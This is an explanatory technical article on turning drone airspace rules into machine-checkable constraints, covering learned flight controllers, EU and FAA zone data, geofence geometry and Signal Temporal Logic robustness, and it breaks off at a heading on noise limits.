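# Airspace rules as constraints for autonomous drones, and how learned flight controllers are checked against them

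## Drone rules and learned flight controllers

An autonomous drone is an unmanned aircraft steered by software. Aviation authorities limit where it may fly, how high and how fast, and some also limit how much noise it may make. Engineers have traditionally written the steering software by hand, as equations that another engineer could read and tune. They now increasingly replace parts of it with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training, and the result is called a *learned flight controller*. Such controllers have beaten world champions at drone racing. But a neural network consists of several thousand numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them whether the drone will stop short of an airport boundary. Engineers therefore have to express the airspace rules in a form that a computer can check, and then show that the network complies with them.

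### From the route to the motors

A quadrotor, the common drone with four propellers, controls its flight only by changing how fast each motor turns. To move sideways, it runs the motors on one side faster than those on the other, which tilts the drone so that part of its thrust points sideways. The software works backwards from the target position, calculating the tilt needed to get there and then the motor speeds that produce it.

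At the top level, a route planner uses a map and a destination to draw a path, usually as a list of waypoints. Guidance then turns the path into a moving target. According to PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, a trajectory generator in this open-source autopilot computes the position, velocity and acceleration the drone should have at each instant, and the autopilot converts the desired acceleration into a tilt and a total thrust. Attitude control compares the desired tilt with the actual one, calculates how fast the drone should rotate to close the gap, and corrects the rotation to match. The last step sets how much thrust each of the four motors should produce.

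Each of these loops is simple. PX4 builds them from P and PID controllers. Both correct a quantity in proportion to its present error, and PID controllers also account for its accumulated error and rate of change. Báča (2024) divides the chain further in *Lecture 2* of a course at the Czech Technical University in Prague, treating translation, force, attitude, angular rate and motors as separate control problems. Every layer depends on a state estimator, which runs alongside the chain and combines satellite positioning, motion sensors and sometimes a camera to estimate the drone's position and motion.

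A learned policy can replace any layer if it accepts the same inputs and produces the outputs that the next layer down requires. It can also replace several neighbouring layers at once, as it does in the best-known systems.

### Reinforcement learning

Most learned flight controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each time step the drone has a *state* (its position, velocity, tilt and so on), the controller issues an *action* (a command to the motors or to a lower control layer), and the training program assigns a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The *policy* is the function that maps the controller's observations to commands. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, over perhaps a million steps, to increase the total reward.

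In *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025), the drone's reward at each step is 1.5 points, minus its distance from the target in metres, minus a term for heading error, minus the size of the change in motor commands since the last step. If the drone leaves a set range of positions and speeds, the attempt ends with a 100-point penalty. A drone hovering one metre from the target, with the correct heading and steady motor commands, therefore earns 0.5 points a step.

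No term in that sum depends on a zone boundary, height above the ground or noise. Even if one did, the policy could not take account of a zone, because its inputs include no map, only the offset from the target, the orientation, the velocities and its own last command. It flies to whatever point the layer above supplies.

### Learned controllers in flight

Swift, a racing system from the University of Zurich, made learned control famous in 2023. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that its policy issued the same commands that a human racing pilot gives, total thrust and rates of rotation, and a lower layer turned these into motor speeds. Swift reached peak speeds of around 22 m/s on an indoor track, won several heats against champion-level pilots and set the fastest time. However, TU Delft (2025) points out that the researchers controlled the track, the hardware and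 the conditions.

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League removed that advantage at a competition on 11 and 12 April 2025. They built the drones, set out 11 gates in a hall of 100 by 30 metres, and allowed one forward camera and onboard motion sensors but no external tracking. A team from Delft University of Technology won the time trial and then a knockout tournament against three human world champions. Its network has three layers of 64 neurons, runs 500 times a second and sends commands straight to the motors, without a hand-written attitude loop. The European Space Agency credits its Advanced Concepts Team with the early development of this type of network (ESA, 2025).

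The Delft drone finished its semi-final in 16.59 s, while Yuki, the human pilot who won the other semi-final, took 20.74 s. The organisers' results give no finishing time for either side in the final. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a rival entry that kept perception, planning and control as separate modules and reached 43.2 km/h in the time trial. The Delft drone reached up to 100 km/h on the competition track. The controller probably does not explain that whole gap, since the teams also estimated position from their camera images differently.

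A racing policy typically fits one drone and one track, while RAPTOR (September 2025) is a single policy for many different quadrotors. Eschmann and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained one small network of 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. The network carries a short memory from step to step, which lets it adjust to the drone it is flying. It flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg without retraining. On a figure-eight course at 5.5 s a loop, the real drones deviated from the reference path by a root-mean-square 0.17 to 0.29 m.

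Anyone can now try a learned flight controller in PX4. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, replaced PX4's whole control cascade, from position target to motor speed, with a neural network and found similar tracking performance. PX4 version 1.17, released in 2026, includes a controller of this kind as an experimental flight mode. PX4's developers intend it for research and bench testing, "not a replacement for the production controller", and the user can switch back to the classical controller at any time. PX4's *RAPTOR* page documents Eschmann's policy as a module for version 1.18, the current stable release, and also labels it "experimental".

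According to PX4's *Neural Network Control*, the RAPTOR module can load a new policy from a memory card, whereas the other module needs a new firmware build. An operator using RAPTOR can therefore change how a drone flies without changing the autopilot's version number, and an approval that refers only to the firmware would not reflect the change.

### Four kinds of rule

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, and its *Part 107* (2025) covers civil drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). In the European Union, the Commission sets common limits, and member states decide where to draw the zones.

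| Kind of rule | One limit in force | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| Where | No flight within 3 nautical miles of a large US stadium, from an hour before a major game until an hour after | FAA |
| How high | 400 ft (122 m) above the ground in the US, 120 m in the EU | FAA; European Commission |
| How fast | 100 mph (161 km/h) over the ground in the US | FAA |
| How loud | 81 dB of sound power for a drone under 900 g in the EU's C1 class | European Commission |

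The stadium rule is an example of a *geographical zone*, a volume of airspace in which an authority forbids or limits drone flight at specified times and under specified conditions. A *no-fly zone* is the strictest kind. Many zones are conditional. Under Part 107, a drone may enter a prohibited or restricted area with permission from the agency in charge, and controlled airspace around an airport with authorisation from air traffic control. A computer that checks a route against the map needs the permissions as well as the shapes of the zones. Authorities publish zones in their own data formats.

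The height limit is much easier to break than the speed limit. Even the Delft racing drone, at 100 km/h, stayed far below the American speed limit, but a drone climbing at a modest 5 m/s reaches the American ceiling in under 25 seconds. Noise differs from both because the European limit applies to the drone as a product and binds its manufacturer, while Part 107 has no noise limit.

Part 107 also makes a person, the remote pilot, "directly responsible" for the flight. The pilot must be able to direct the aircraft, and either the pilot or an observer must keep it in sight. These rules are poorly suited to a drone that flies itself beyond anyone's view, so the FAA proposed a separate Part 108 in 2025.

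### Why a planner and a controller break different rules

Suppose a drone is flying at 15 m/s towards the edge of a no-fly zone, needs half a second to react, and can then brake at 4 m/s². It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m while reacting and 15² ÷ (2 × 4) = 28.1 m while braking, so it has to start reacting at least 35.6 m from the edge.

If the planner's map lacks the zone, the route runs straight across the boundary and the drone breaks the rule, however well the attitude controller and the other lower layers work. Such errors in geometry or data repeat on every flight along the route, and someone with a correct map can find them before take-off. A boundary can also go missing after the planner has produced a correct route. When a stored boundary fails to load, PX4 version 1.18 clears it and alerts the operator, whereas earlier versions could leave a partly loaded one active.

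An attitude controller breaks the rule in a different way, by tilting the drone too little. To brake at 4 m/s² without losing height, a quadrotor has to lean back by about 22 degrees (ignoring air resistance). If the controller holds only 17 degrees, the braking falls to 3 m/s², the drone needs 45 m to stop, and it ends up more than 9 m inside the zone, even though the map and route were correct and the command to brake came on time. The error can depend on the wind, the battery and the load, so it may occur on only one flight in a hundred.

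Meeting the other limits also depends on different parts of the flight system. Height depends on the planner's knowledge of the terrain and on how well the controller holds altitude. Eschmann and colleagues found in a simulator that RAPTOR kept control of a quadrotor with more than twice the thrust-to-weight ratio of any used in its training, but with a substantial height error, so a stable controller can still fly a drone above the height limit. Speed depends mostly on guidance, which sets the target speed. Noise comes from the propellers and so depends on the motor commands, but the planner's route determines which houses the drone passes.

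All this assumes that the controller has separate layers. In a conventional stack, an engineer can inspect the target speed that guidance passes down and cap it. A network that maps estimated state directly to motor commands, like Delft's, has no such intermediate signal, so the engineer loses the easiest place to enforce a limit.

### Testing and verification

*Testing* means flying the drone, or a simulation of it, repeatedly and counting how often it breaks the rule. *Verification* means using a mathematical model of the drone and its controller to prove that no flight the model allows can break the rule.

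Bahnam and colleagues report a success rate of 88.4 per cent, or 38 of 43 real flights, for the Delft team's most reliable network. By the usual statistics, that result is consistent with a true success rate of about 76 to 95 per cent. Even after *n* independent flights without a breach, the standard 95 per cent upper bound on the breach rate is roughly 3/*n*, so an operator who wants to claim fewer than one breach in 10,000 flights needs about 30,000 flights without one. Those flights must take place under the conditions in which the drone will later work, and the count restarts after any retraining.

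Verification can cover infinitely many flights, so it doesn't depend on how many are tested. For the braking drone, the proof takes one line. Stopping distance grows with speed and delay and shrinks with stronger braking, so any drone that flies at 15 m/s or less, reacts within 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s² or more will stop within 35.6 m. The difficulty is showing that the drone always brakes at 4 m/s² or more. An engineer can often derive such a bound from the formula of a hand-written controller, but a learned controller's braking depends on thousands of trained numbers, so the bound itself needs proof.

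A proof also holds only for the model it is based on. Bahnam and colleagues ran 100 simulated flights for each of their networks, randomly varying the drone's physical properties by up to 30 per cent. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors in camera-based positioning that caused some of the real crashes. A proof based on the same model would have missed those crashes too.

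Engineers and regulators disagree about how to ensure compliance, and there are four main views. The first is that the operator is responsible for the flight, whatever software the drone runs. Many machine-learning researchers would rather build the rules into training, so that the policy tends to obey them. People who work on formal verification want a proof, before take-off, that no flight covered by the model can break a rule. Supporters of runtime assurance would let the learned controller fly without such a proof and have a simple, trusted monitor override it whenever it is about to cross a limit.

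## No-fly zones as data and geometry

A drone can stay out of a no-fly zone only if its software has the boundary as numbers. Article 15 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the European Commission's main rules for flying drones, lets each EU member state define geographical zones for reasons of safety, security, privacy or the environment. Since 1 January 2022, states have had to publish these zones, with their periods of validity, in a "common unique digital format".

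The Commission requires the data for *geo-awareness*, a function that detects a possible breach of a zone and alerts the remote pilot, who then has to act. A European standard, EN 4709-003, sets requirements for that function. A *geofence* can use the same file, but it is a software function that itself keeps a drone out of a zone or inside one.

Article 15 lets a state ban all drones or only some flights from a zone, require permission in advance, or admit only certain classes of drone or drones with particular equipment. A state can also exempt flights in a zone from some limits of the EU's low-risk "open" category. Software that treated every published zone as forbidden would therefore keep drones out of places where they may fly.

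### A zone as a record

The current format is ED-318, published in *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange* (2024) by EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment. Switzerland, which is outside the EU but has applied the EU's drone regulation since 2023, has its own version of the format. *Zone geografiche UAS* (Imoberdorf and Poli, 2025) lists that version's fields and permitted codes. The record below describes an invented chemical plant, using Swiss codes and simplified field names.

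| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | TST-001 |
| Type | PROHIBITED |
| Reason | SENSITIVE |
| Outline (longitude, latitude) | (8.00000, 47.00000), (8.00526, 47.00000), (8.00394, 47.00270), (8.00000, 47.00180) |
| Floor | 0 m AGL |
| Ceiling | 120 m AGL |
| Active | Monday to Friday, 07:00 to 18:00, local time |
| Authority | Example Aviation Office, role INFORMATION |

An outline is either a polygon, as here, or a circle around a point. The floor and ceiling each need a height reference, which can be the ground (AGL), mean sea level (AMSL) or the ellipsoid (WGS84), the smooth mathematical surface that satellite positioning uses. In Switzerland mean sea level lies roughly 50 m above the ellipsoid, so confusing the two puts the ceiling about 50 m too high or too low. The active hours can also depend on civil sunrise or sunset, which the software then has to calculate for the day and place.

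A zone's type determines what a drone may do inside it. Besides PROHIBITED, the types include REQ_AUTHORIZATION, for zones that need explicit permission, and CONDITIONAL, for zones open only to operators who meet a condition written as a logical expression. NO_RESTRICTION marks zones without restrictions, and USPACE marks airspace where the EU's rules for digital drone-traffic services apply. For a zone that needs permission, the record identifies the authority to ask. The permission comes later and goes to one operator, so the operator has to load it separately.

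A flight breaches the zone only if the drone is inside the outline, its height is between the floor and ceiling, the zone is active, and the operator has no valid permission or exemption. A drone could fly over the invented plant on a Saturday because the zone is inactive then.

### From ED-269 to ED-318

EUROCAE first defined the data format that authorities use to record zones in ED-269, its 2020 performance standard for geofencing. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, accepted Chapter 8 of that document as the common format. The format soon had to serve other purposes, such as dynamic airspace reconfiguration, which temporarily changes where drones may fly, and states that were using it asked for improvements. EUROCAE therefore published a separate data specification, ED-318, in February 2024. According to EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2025), it removed the data chapters from ED-269 in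 January 2025.

ED-318 files use GeoJSON, an open format for map shapes that ordinary mapping software can read. GeoJSON puts longitude before latitude, the reverse of the usual order. A program that swaps the two would place the invented Swiss plant in the Horn of Africa.

To ease the change, the Swiss aviation office has worked with InterUSS, an open-source Linux Foundation project, on a conversion script. The script watches for a new ED-269 file and automatically rewrites it as ED-318 GeoJSON, but it can't supply details that the old file lacks. Unmanned Airspace's *Anticipating future needs*, written ahead of a November 2025 workshop, described the script as still in development and the format as an easier problem than data quality and coordination.

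Many countries do not publish a file of their no-fly zones that could be converted. DroneTrake, a company that serves professional drone operators, surveyed about 30 European countries and last checked its results on 7 September 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Just eleven European countries publish UAS geo zone information in correct format*, eleven offered a file that others may reuse, four published one without granting permission to use it, and fourteen published none. DroneTrake has an interest in free data, and only six of the fourteen are EU members, though those six include Italy and Poland. Italy provides its zones in other forms, as coordinates in the running text of an aeronautical publication, on a map for personal use only, and through a machine interface with restricted access.

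Switzerland was still publishing its zones in ED-269 at the time of the survey. Czechia published GeoJSON boundaries, the only legally binding version, and a simplified ED-318 set for geo-awareness. Simplifying an outline moves parts of it, so a drone near an edge could be inside a zone in one version and outside it in the other. The Irish Aviation Authority's *UAS Geographical Zones* links to a GeoJSON file with the warning "reference only, not to be used for navigation". EASA tells operators not to plan flights with its test map of Irish and Spanish zones in ED-318.

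### American flight restrictions

On 16 October 2026 the FAA banned unauthorised drone flights along the Mexican border with a *temporary flight restriction*, the American instrument for closing airspace at short notice. The restriction covers a strip from the border to one nautical mile (1,852 m) north, from the surface to 400 ft (Ryan, 2026, *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border*). The announcement gave no end date, so software that reads the restriction has to treat a missing end time as "still active". It also defined the strip by distance from the border and listed no corners. In Texas the border follows the Rio Grande, so whoever turns the strip into a polygon has to trace every bend and draw a second line a nautical mile away.

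The FAA's *Designation—Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (proposed in May 2026) would create a different kind of restriction for permanent sites, the Unmanned Aircraft Flight Restriction (UAFR). Congress had ordered a process of this kind ten years earlier. Owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as refineries, power stations, railway yards and state prisons, could apply for a UAFR if they showed a safety or security need. The FAA estimated the proposal's costs using a scenario of more than 9,000 restricted sites.

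A standard UAFR would let many drones through. Operators flying under any of five sets of FAA rules, including Part 107, could cross the site if they notified it, broadcast the drone's identity and position by radio, and took the shortest practicable time. A program can check the notification and the broadcast, but someone would have to choose a number for "shortest practicable". A special UAFR, for sites facing a credible threat, would come much closer to a no-fly zone. It would allow only the responsible agency's own flights and flights approved by both that agency and the FAA Administrator. Special UAFRs would last five years.

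A UAFR's outline must stay within the applicant's property, though it may consist of several separate pieces, and the FAA intends to draw the "smallest practicable polygon". The ceiling is normally 400 ft above the ground. If the tallest structure exceeds 300 ft, the FAA adds 100 ft to its height and rounds up to the next 50 ft, so a 310 ft smokestack gives a ceiling of 450 ft. To make the restriction easy for pilots to understand, the FAA applies one ceiling across the whole outline and keeps the UAFR active around the clock, either all year or for one continuous period of up to 290 days.

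The outline stays on the applicant's own land, so there is no buffer outside the fence. The drone in the earlier braking example needs 35.6 m to react and stop, so it would have to start reacting while still over the neighbour's property. The FAA asked for comments on whether some sites should have wider boundaries.

The rule is still a proposal. The FAA extended the comment deadline from 6 July to 5 August 2026 at the request of the New York attorney general's office, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure*. Chemical manufacturers welcomed the plan, while drone industry groups want to protect access for inspection, farming and other lawful work.

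If the FAA adopts the proposal, a UAFR will be a legal designation with no physical or electronic fence. The FAA calls it a "virtual no trespassing sign" and says manufacturers may use its public database of the zones. Under the proposed rule, nobody may operate an unmanned aircraft "within" a UAFR contrary to its restrictions, unless the access rules permit it (Federal Register, 2026). A computer can use geometry to determine whether a drone is within a UAFR.

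### Testing whether the drone is inside

The first step is to convert degrees into metres. At 47 degrees north, one degree of latitude is about 111.2 km and one degree of longitude is about 76.1 km. With the origin at the south-western corner of TST-001, *x* pointing east and *y* pointing north, the four corners are A (0, 0), B (400, 0), C (300, 300) and D (0, 200), to within half a metre.

The standard test for whether a drone is inside a polygonal no-fly zone draws a ray from the drone in any direction and counts the edges it crosses. Each crossing takes the ray into or out of the zone. The ray eventually ends up outside, so the drone is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd (2021), in *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, describe this as the usual method for polygonal geofences.

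Suppose the drone is at (100, 150) and the ray points east. An edge from (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*₂, *y*₂) can meet the ray only if one end lies above *y* = 150 and the other does not. That rules out AB, which lies entirely along *y* = 0, and CD, which runs from 300 down to 200. The other two edges meet the line *y* = 150 at

*x* = *x*₁ + (150 − *y*₁)(*x*₂ − *x*₁) ÷ (*y*₂ − *y*₁).

For BC this gives 400 + 150 × (−100) ÷ 300 = 350, which is east of the drone and counts as a crossing. For DA it gives 0, which is to the west and doesn't count. Only one crossing counts, so the drone is inside. A drone at (−50, 150) has both crossings to its east and is outside. A drone at (380, 150) has none to its east and is also outside.

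A program can miscount crossings when the ray passes through a corner. From (−50, 200), the ray passes exactly through D, where CD and DA meet. A program that counts both edges, plus the crossing on BC, gets three and wrongly places the drone inside the zone. It can avoid this by treating an end as "above" only if its *y* is strictly greater than the drone's. CD then counts, because C is above and D is not, but DA doesn't, because neither of its ends is above. The total is two, which correctly places the drone outside the zone.

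The calculation takes a few operations per edge. Even with 9,000 zones, a program can draw a rectangle around each one, discard the zones whose rectangles are far from the drone, and run the full calculation on the few that remain.

### Distance to the boundary

Checking only whether a drone is inside a no-fly zone detects a violation too late, because the drone needs room to brake. Software therefore often calculates the *signed distance*, which is the distance to the nearest point of the zone's boundary, positive outside the zone and negative inside.

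To find it, the program takes each edge in turn and looks for the closest point on it. For an edge from P to Q and a drone at R, that point lies a fraction *t* of the way along, where

*t* = (R − P) · (Q − P) ÷ |Q − P|².

The dot multiplies the two *x* differences, multiplies the two *y* differences, and adds the results. If *t* is below 0 or above 1, the closest point on the edge is the corner at that end. For the drone at (100, 150) and the edge from D to C, *t* is (100 × 300 − 50 × 100) ÷ 100,000 = 0.25, so the closest point is (75, 225), 79.1 m away. The other three edges are at least 100 m away, and the ray test has already shown that the drone is inside, so the signed distance is −79.1 m. The shortest way out is towards (75, 225).

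The program must limit *t* to the range from 0 to 1, or the computed distance can be too short. For a drone at (−30, −40), diagonally off corner A, the true distance is 50 m, but extending edge DA into an endless line would give 30 m.

At (−50, 150) the signed distance is +50 m. A drone flying east from there at 15 m/s has 14.4 m, or just under a second, before it must start to react. If the drone is outside the outline by *h* horizontally and also above the ceiling by *v*, its distance from the zone is √(*h*² + *v*²).

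TST-001 is a *keep-out* zone, so the signed distance must stay above zero. For a *keep-in* zone, such as the area where an operator has approval to fly, the signed distance must stay below zero because the drone must remain inside. When several zones apply, the software calculates the margin for each and uses the smallest. NASA's Safeguard system combines both kinds of zone, and Vagal and colleagues describe it as having separate layers for warning the operator and for terminating the flight. With signed distance, each of these layers needs only a threshold, such as a warning at 100 m.

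### Cutting a corner between two checks

Software that checks the drone's position only at intervals can miss a violation between checks. Suppose the drone flies due north along *x* = 396 at 15 m/s, past corner B, and the software runs the ray test once a second. One check finds it at *y* = −2 and the next at *y* = 13. Both points are outside the zone, so the log shows no violation. But the drone entered through edge AB at *y* = 0 and left through BC at *y* = 12, so it spent 0.8 s inside the zone and got almost 3 m inside the boundary.

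One remedy is to test the straight line between the two positions against every edge, which would catch this breach at both crossings. It fails if the drone swerved between checks. Signed distance gives a guarantee for any path. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the distances from the zone at two successive checks, and *L* the greatest length the drone could have flown between them. If it touched the zone after flying a length *s*, then *d*₁ is at most *s* and *d*₂ is at most *L* − *s*. Together they come to at most *L*. So whenever

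*d*₁ + *d*₂ > *L*,

the drone cannot have entered the zone. In the corner example the distances are 2 m and 0.3 m and *L* is 15 m, so the test refuses to clear the flight.

The test also fails to clear some flights that stayed outside the zone. A drone flying parallel to an edge, 7 m outside it, fails at one check a second because 7 + 7 is less than *L*, which is 15 m. At ten checks a second, *L* shrinks to 1.5 m and the same flight passes easily. More frequent checks therefore allow the test to clear flights closer to a zone.

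### Verified polygon software

The corner case in the ray test can go unnoticed through thousands of test flights, since a drone rarely lines up exactly with a corner. To rule out such bugs in NASA's PolyCARP library of polygon algorithms, researchers at NASA proved the algorithms correct in PVS, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The library includes tests of whether a point is inside a polygon and whether a moving point will enter one. The second test is useful for paths that cut across a corner, because it checks the whole straight path over a period of time.

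Those proofs assume exact arithmetic, but flight computers round numbers. A rounding error can make a program take the wrong branch, for instance by placing an edge's end just above the drone when it is just below. Moscato, Titolo and colleagues addressed this in *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm* (2019). They started from a PolyCARP-style test that counts how often the outline winds around the point, and automatically generated code that warns when rounding could change the answer. A geofence can then treat a warning as if the drone were inside the polygon. The proof does not cover errors in the polygon or position that the program receives.

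### Building zones from map data

Some zones have no published outline, or appear during the flight. Vagal and colleagues built theirs automatically from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, and wanted outlines that fit closely. An L-shaped site made from a 100 by 100 m square with a 50 by 50 m notch in one corner has an area of 7,500 m². The smallest circle around it covers about 15,700 m², more than double. The *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the site, covers 8,750 m² and still closes off half the notch.

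An *alpha shape* can follow the notch. The program starts with many points along the site's outline and a disk of fixed radius. It joins two points with an edge wherever the disk can touch both with no other point inside it. A very large disk gives the convex hull, and a very small one joins nothing. The radius has to be at least half the gap between neighbouring points, or the outline breaks, but small enough for the disk to fit into the notches. If the map gives only the six corners of the L, no radius works, because a disk big enough to join the ends of a 100 m wall also bridges the notch, so the program has to add points along the walls first.

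To plan routes, the method adds a *Voronoi diagram*, which divides the map into cells, one for each point. Every location in a cell is closer to that cell's point than to any other. A border between two cells is equally far from both points, so it is a natural route between two obstacles. A standard shortest-path search then chooses which borders to follow.

Vagal and colleagues tested the system in Microsoft's AirSim simulator and on a quadcopter costing under $500, in south-east England. They computed 1,309 geofences and found that the alpha shapes enclosed real sites more tightly than automatically drawn polygons, though people judged the fit by eye and the comparison left out hand-drawn polygons. Alpha shapes took one to two seconds longer to generate, which matters little if the drone does this before take-off. Checking for a breach took about 0.27 s on the real drone with either method.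 At 15 m/s the drone flies about 4 m during each check, so *d*₁ + *d*₂ in the distance test above would have to exceed 4 m.

OpenStreetMap has no altitude data for these sites, so the outlines have no floor or ceiling, and they also have no legal force. An alpha shape around a prison shows where the walls are, but the operator must obey whatever zone an authority has issued, which may extend well beyond the walls or may not exist. A drone therefore still needs the authority's coordinates to follow airspace rules. The technique suits obstacles and other drones, and it could help a site owner draft the small polygon the FAA wants in an application.

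## Height, speed and noise limits as formulas

Signed distance turns a no-fly zone into one number that must stay above zero. Height and speed limits are simpler, because the number is just the drone's height or speed. But many airspace rules have time limits or exceptions, such as "until 18:00" or "except near a tower", that a single number can't express. Engineers can write these rules in *Signal Temporal Logic* (STL), a formal language for stating conditions that measured quantities must meet over time.

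### Always, eventually and until

The simplest STL formula compares a measured quantity with a number. For example, *v* ≤ 10 means a speed of at most 10 m/s. "And", "or", "not" and "if … then" join these comparisons into larger formulas. Three more operators add time, each with a window in seconds counted from the present.

- always[*a*, *b*] *P* is true if *P* holds at every moment in the window.
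- eventually[*a*, *b*] *P* is true if *P* holds at one or more moments in the window.
- *P* until[*a*, *b*] *Q* is true if *Q* holds at some moment in the window and *P* holds all the way up to it.

In *Learning-'N-Flying*, Rodionova, Pant and colleagues (2021) describe a drone that has to reach a goal within 6 s without entering an unsafe area. They write this requirement as "eventually[0, 6] in the goal" and "always[0, 6] not in the unsafe area", joined by "and".

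The invented chemical plant TST-001 closes its airspace until 18:00 on weekdays. Suppose a drone takes off nearby at 17:59 on a Friday, and let *d* be its distance from the zone in metres. For this flight the rule is

always[0, 60] (*d* > 0).

After 60 seconds the formula places no condition on the drone, which may then cross the plant. Software that handles any take-off time can keep the clock inside the formula instead, with *T* as the length of the flight:

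always[0, *T*] (if the zone is active then *d* > 0).

The American speed limit of 100 mph is 44.7 m/s, so it becomes always[0, *T*] (*v* ≤ 44.7). The limit applies to groundspeed. If an engineer used airspeed for *v*, a drone with an airspeed of 40 m/s and a 10 m/s tailwind would pass the check even though its groundspeed of 50 m/s is over the legal limit.

The height limit has an exception for work on tall structures. Under Part 107, a drone within 400 ft of a structure may climb to 400 ft above the structure's top. On flat ground, with *h* for the drone's height, *r* for its distance from the structure and *s* for the structure's height, all in feet, the rule is

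always[0, *T*] (*h* ≤ 400 or (*r* ≤ 400 and *h* ≤ *s* + 400)).

The software needs a map of structures to evaluate the formula. An engineer also has to decide whether to measure the 400 ft from the structure's center or its edge. Rounding also matters slightly, since 400 ft is 121.92 m and a limit of 122 m lets the drone fly 8 cm too high.

"Until" looks like the obvious operator for permissions. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, give the example of a drone that must visit an authorisation region before it enters a restricted corridor:

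not (in the corridor) until[0, *T*] (in the authorisation region).

This works for their mission but would model a legal permission poorly. "Until" is true only if its second part happens, so a drone that never gets permission and never goes near the corridor violates the formula. The formula also places no condition on the drone once permission has arrived, so if the permission runs out after ten minutes, the drone may still enter an hour later. A better version is always[0, *T*] (if in the corridor then permission is valid), which avoids both problems.

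### Robustness

*Robustness* is a number that measures by how much a flight satisfies (positive) or breaks (negative) an STL formula. A true-or-false result would be the same for a drone that stops 1 cm from a zone and one that stops 1 km away, but their robustness differs. A program computes robustness from the innermost parts of the formula outwards.

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| *v* ≤ 44.7 | 44.7 − *v* |
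| not *P* | that of *P* with the sign reversed |
| *P* and *Q* | the smaller of the two |
| *P* or *Q* | the larger of the two |
| always *P* | the smallest value of *P* in the window |
| eventually *P* | the largest value of *P* in the window |

"Until" combines these steps. For each moment when *Q* could start to hold, the program takes the smaller of *Q*'s value at that moment and *P*'s lowest value up to then. It keeps the largest of these results.

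Suppose a drone flying towards a no-fly zone at 15 m/s starts to react 40 m from the edge. It begins braking 0.5 s later, at 4 m/s², and its software samples its state once a second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the zone (m) | 40.0 | 25.5 | 14.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Speed (m/s) | 15 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The robustness of always[0, 4] (*d* > 0) is the smallest distance, 4.5 m. If the drone brakes at only 3 m/s², it stops 5 m inside the zone, and the robustness over the whole braking period is −5 m.

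The speed cap has a robustness of 44.7 − 15 = 29.7 m/s on the same flight. If the engineer joins the two rules with "and", the program takes the smaller of 4.5 and 29.7, although the first is in metres and the second is in metres per second. Dividing each margin by a typical value first removes the units, but the engineer's choice of typical values then affects which rule looks closer to being broken.

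The height rule shows how an exception changes the margin. Suppose a drone climbs steadily as it approaches a 300 ft mast, near which its ceiling is 700 ft. If *r* is the drone's horizontal distance from the mast and *h* is its height, both in feet, the exception's margin is the smaller of 400 − *r* and 700 − *h*. "Or" joins the exception to the ordinary height limit, so the rule's margin is the larger of the exception's margin and the ordinary limit's margin.

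| Time (s) | Height (ft) | Distance from mast (ft) | Margin under 400 ft | Margin under the exception | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 340 | 700 | 60 | −300 | 60 |
| 5 | 380 | 565 | 20 | −165 | 20 |
| 10 | 420 | 430 | −20 | −30 | −20 |
| 15 | 460 | 295 | −60 | 105 | 105 |
| 20 | 500 | 160 | −100 | 200 | 200 |

The robustness is −20 ft because the drone climbed too early. At 10 s it was above 400 ft but still 30 ft too far from the mast for the exception to apply.

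If the software had started sampling two seconds later, at 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22 s, the same flight would have scored +4 ft. The drone passed 400 ft at 7.5 s and came within range of the mast at 11.1 s, so it was in breach for 3.6 s, entirely between the samples at 7 and 12 s. Robustness computed from samples can therefore miss a breach, and needs the same care as the distance checks at a zone's corner.

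### What a positive margin is good for

A flight satisfies its formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative, while a value of exactly zero is inconclusive. Rodionova and colleagues also use a stronger property: if a flight has a robustness of 4.5 m, any other flight that stays within 4.5 m of it at every sample also satisfies the formula. They call this space around the planned path a *robustness tube*.

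The tube lets engineers treat the planner and the controller separately. *Co-design of Control and Planning for Multi-rotor UAVs with Signal Temporal* (Pant, Yin and colleagues, 2020) first calculates the farthest its controller could stray from a planned path, then has the planner choose paths with a robustness larger than that distance. The planner also makes the formula hold between samples. In one simulated mission, two drones had to reach a goal within 8 s, avoid a no-fly zone and stay 0.2 m apart.

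That method needs a worst-case error, which is hard to get for a learned controller. Eschmann and colleagues measured a small average deviation for RAPTOR, but a controller with that average could still stray by a metre once per lap.

A drone can also deliberately use some of its margin. Rodionova and colleagues propose a scheme in which each drone plans its route independently. When two drones detect a coming conflict, a neural network picks the directions in which to separate them, and a conventional optimiser computes manoeuvres that keep each drone inside its tube, so both missions still satisfy their formulas. Each tube's radius must be at least half the required separation. In simulations that met its assumptions, the method failed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases and ran in about 10 ms.

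### Noise limits on the aircraft

Authorities limit how loud a type of drone may be and how much noise its flights may cause in one place.

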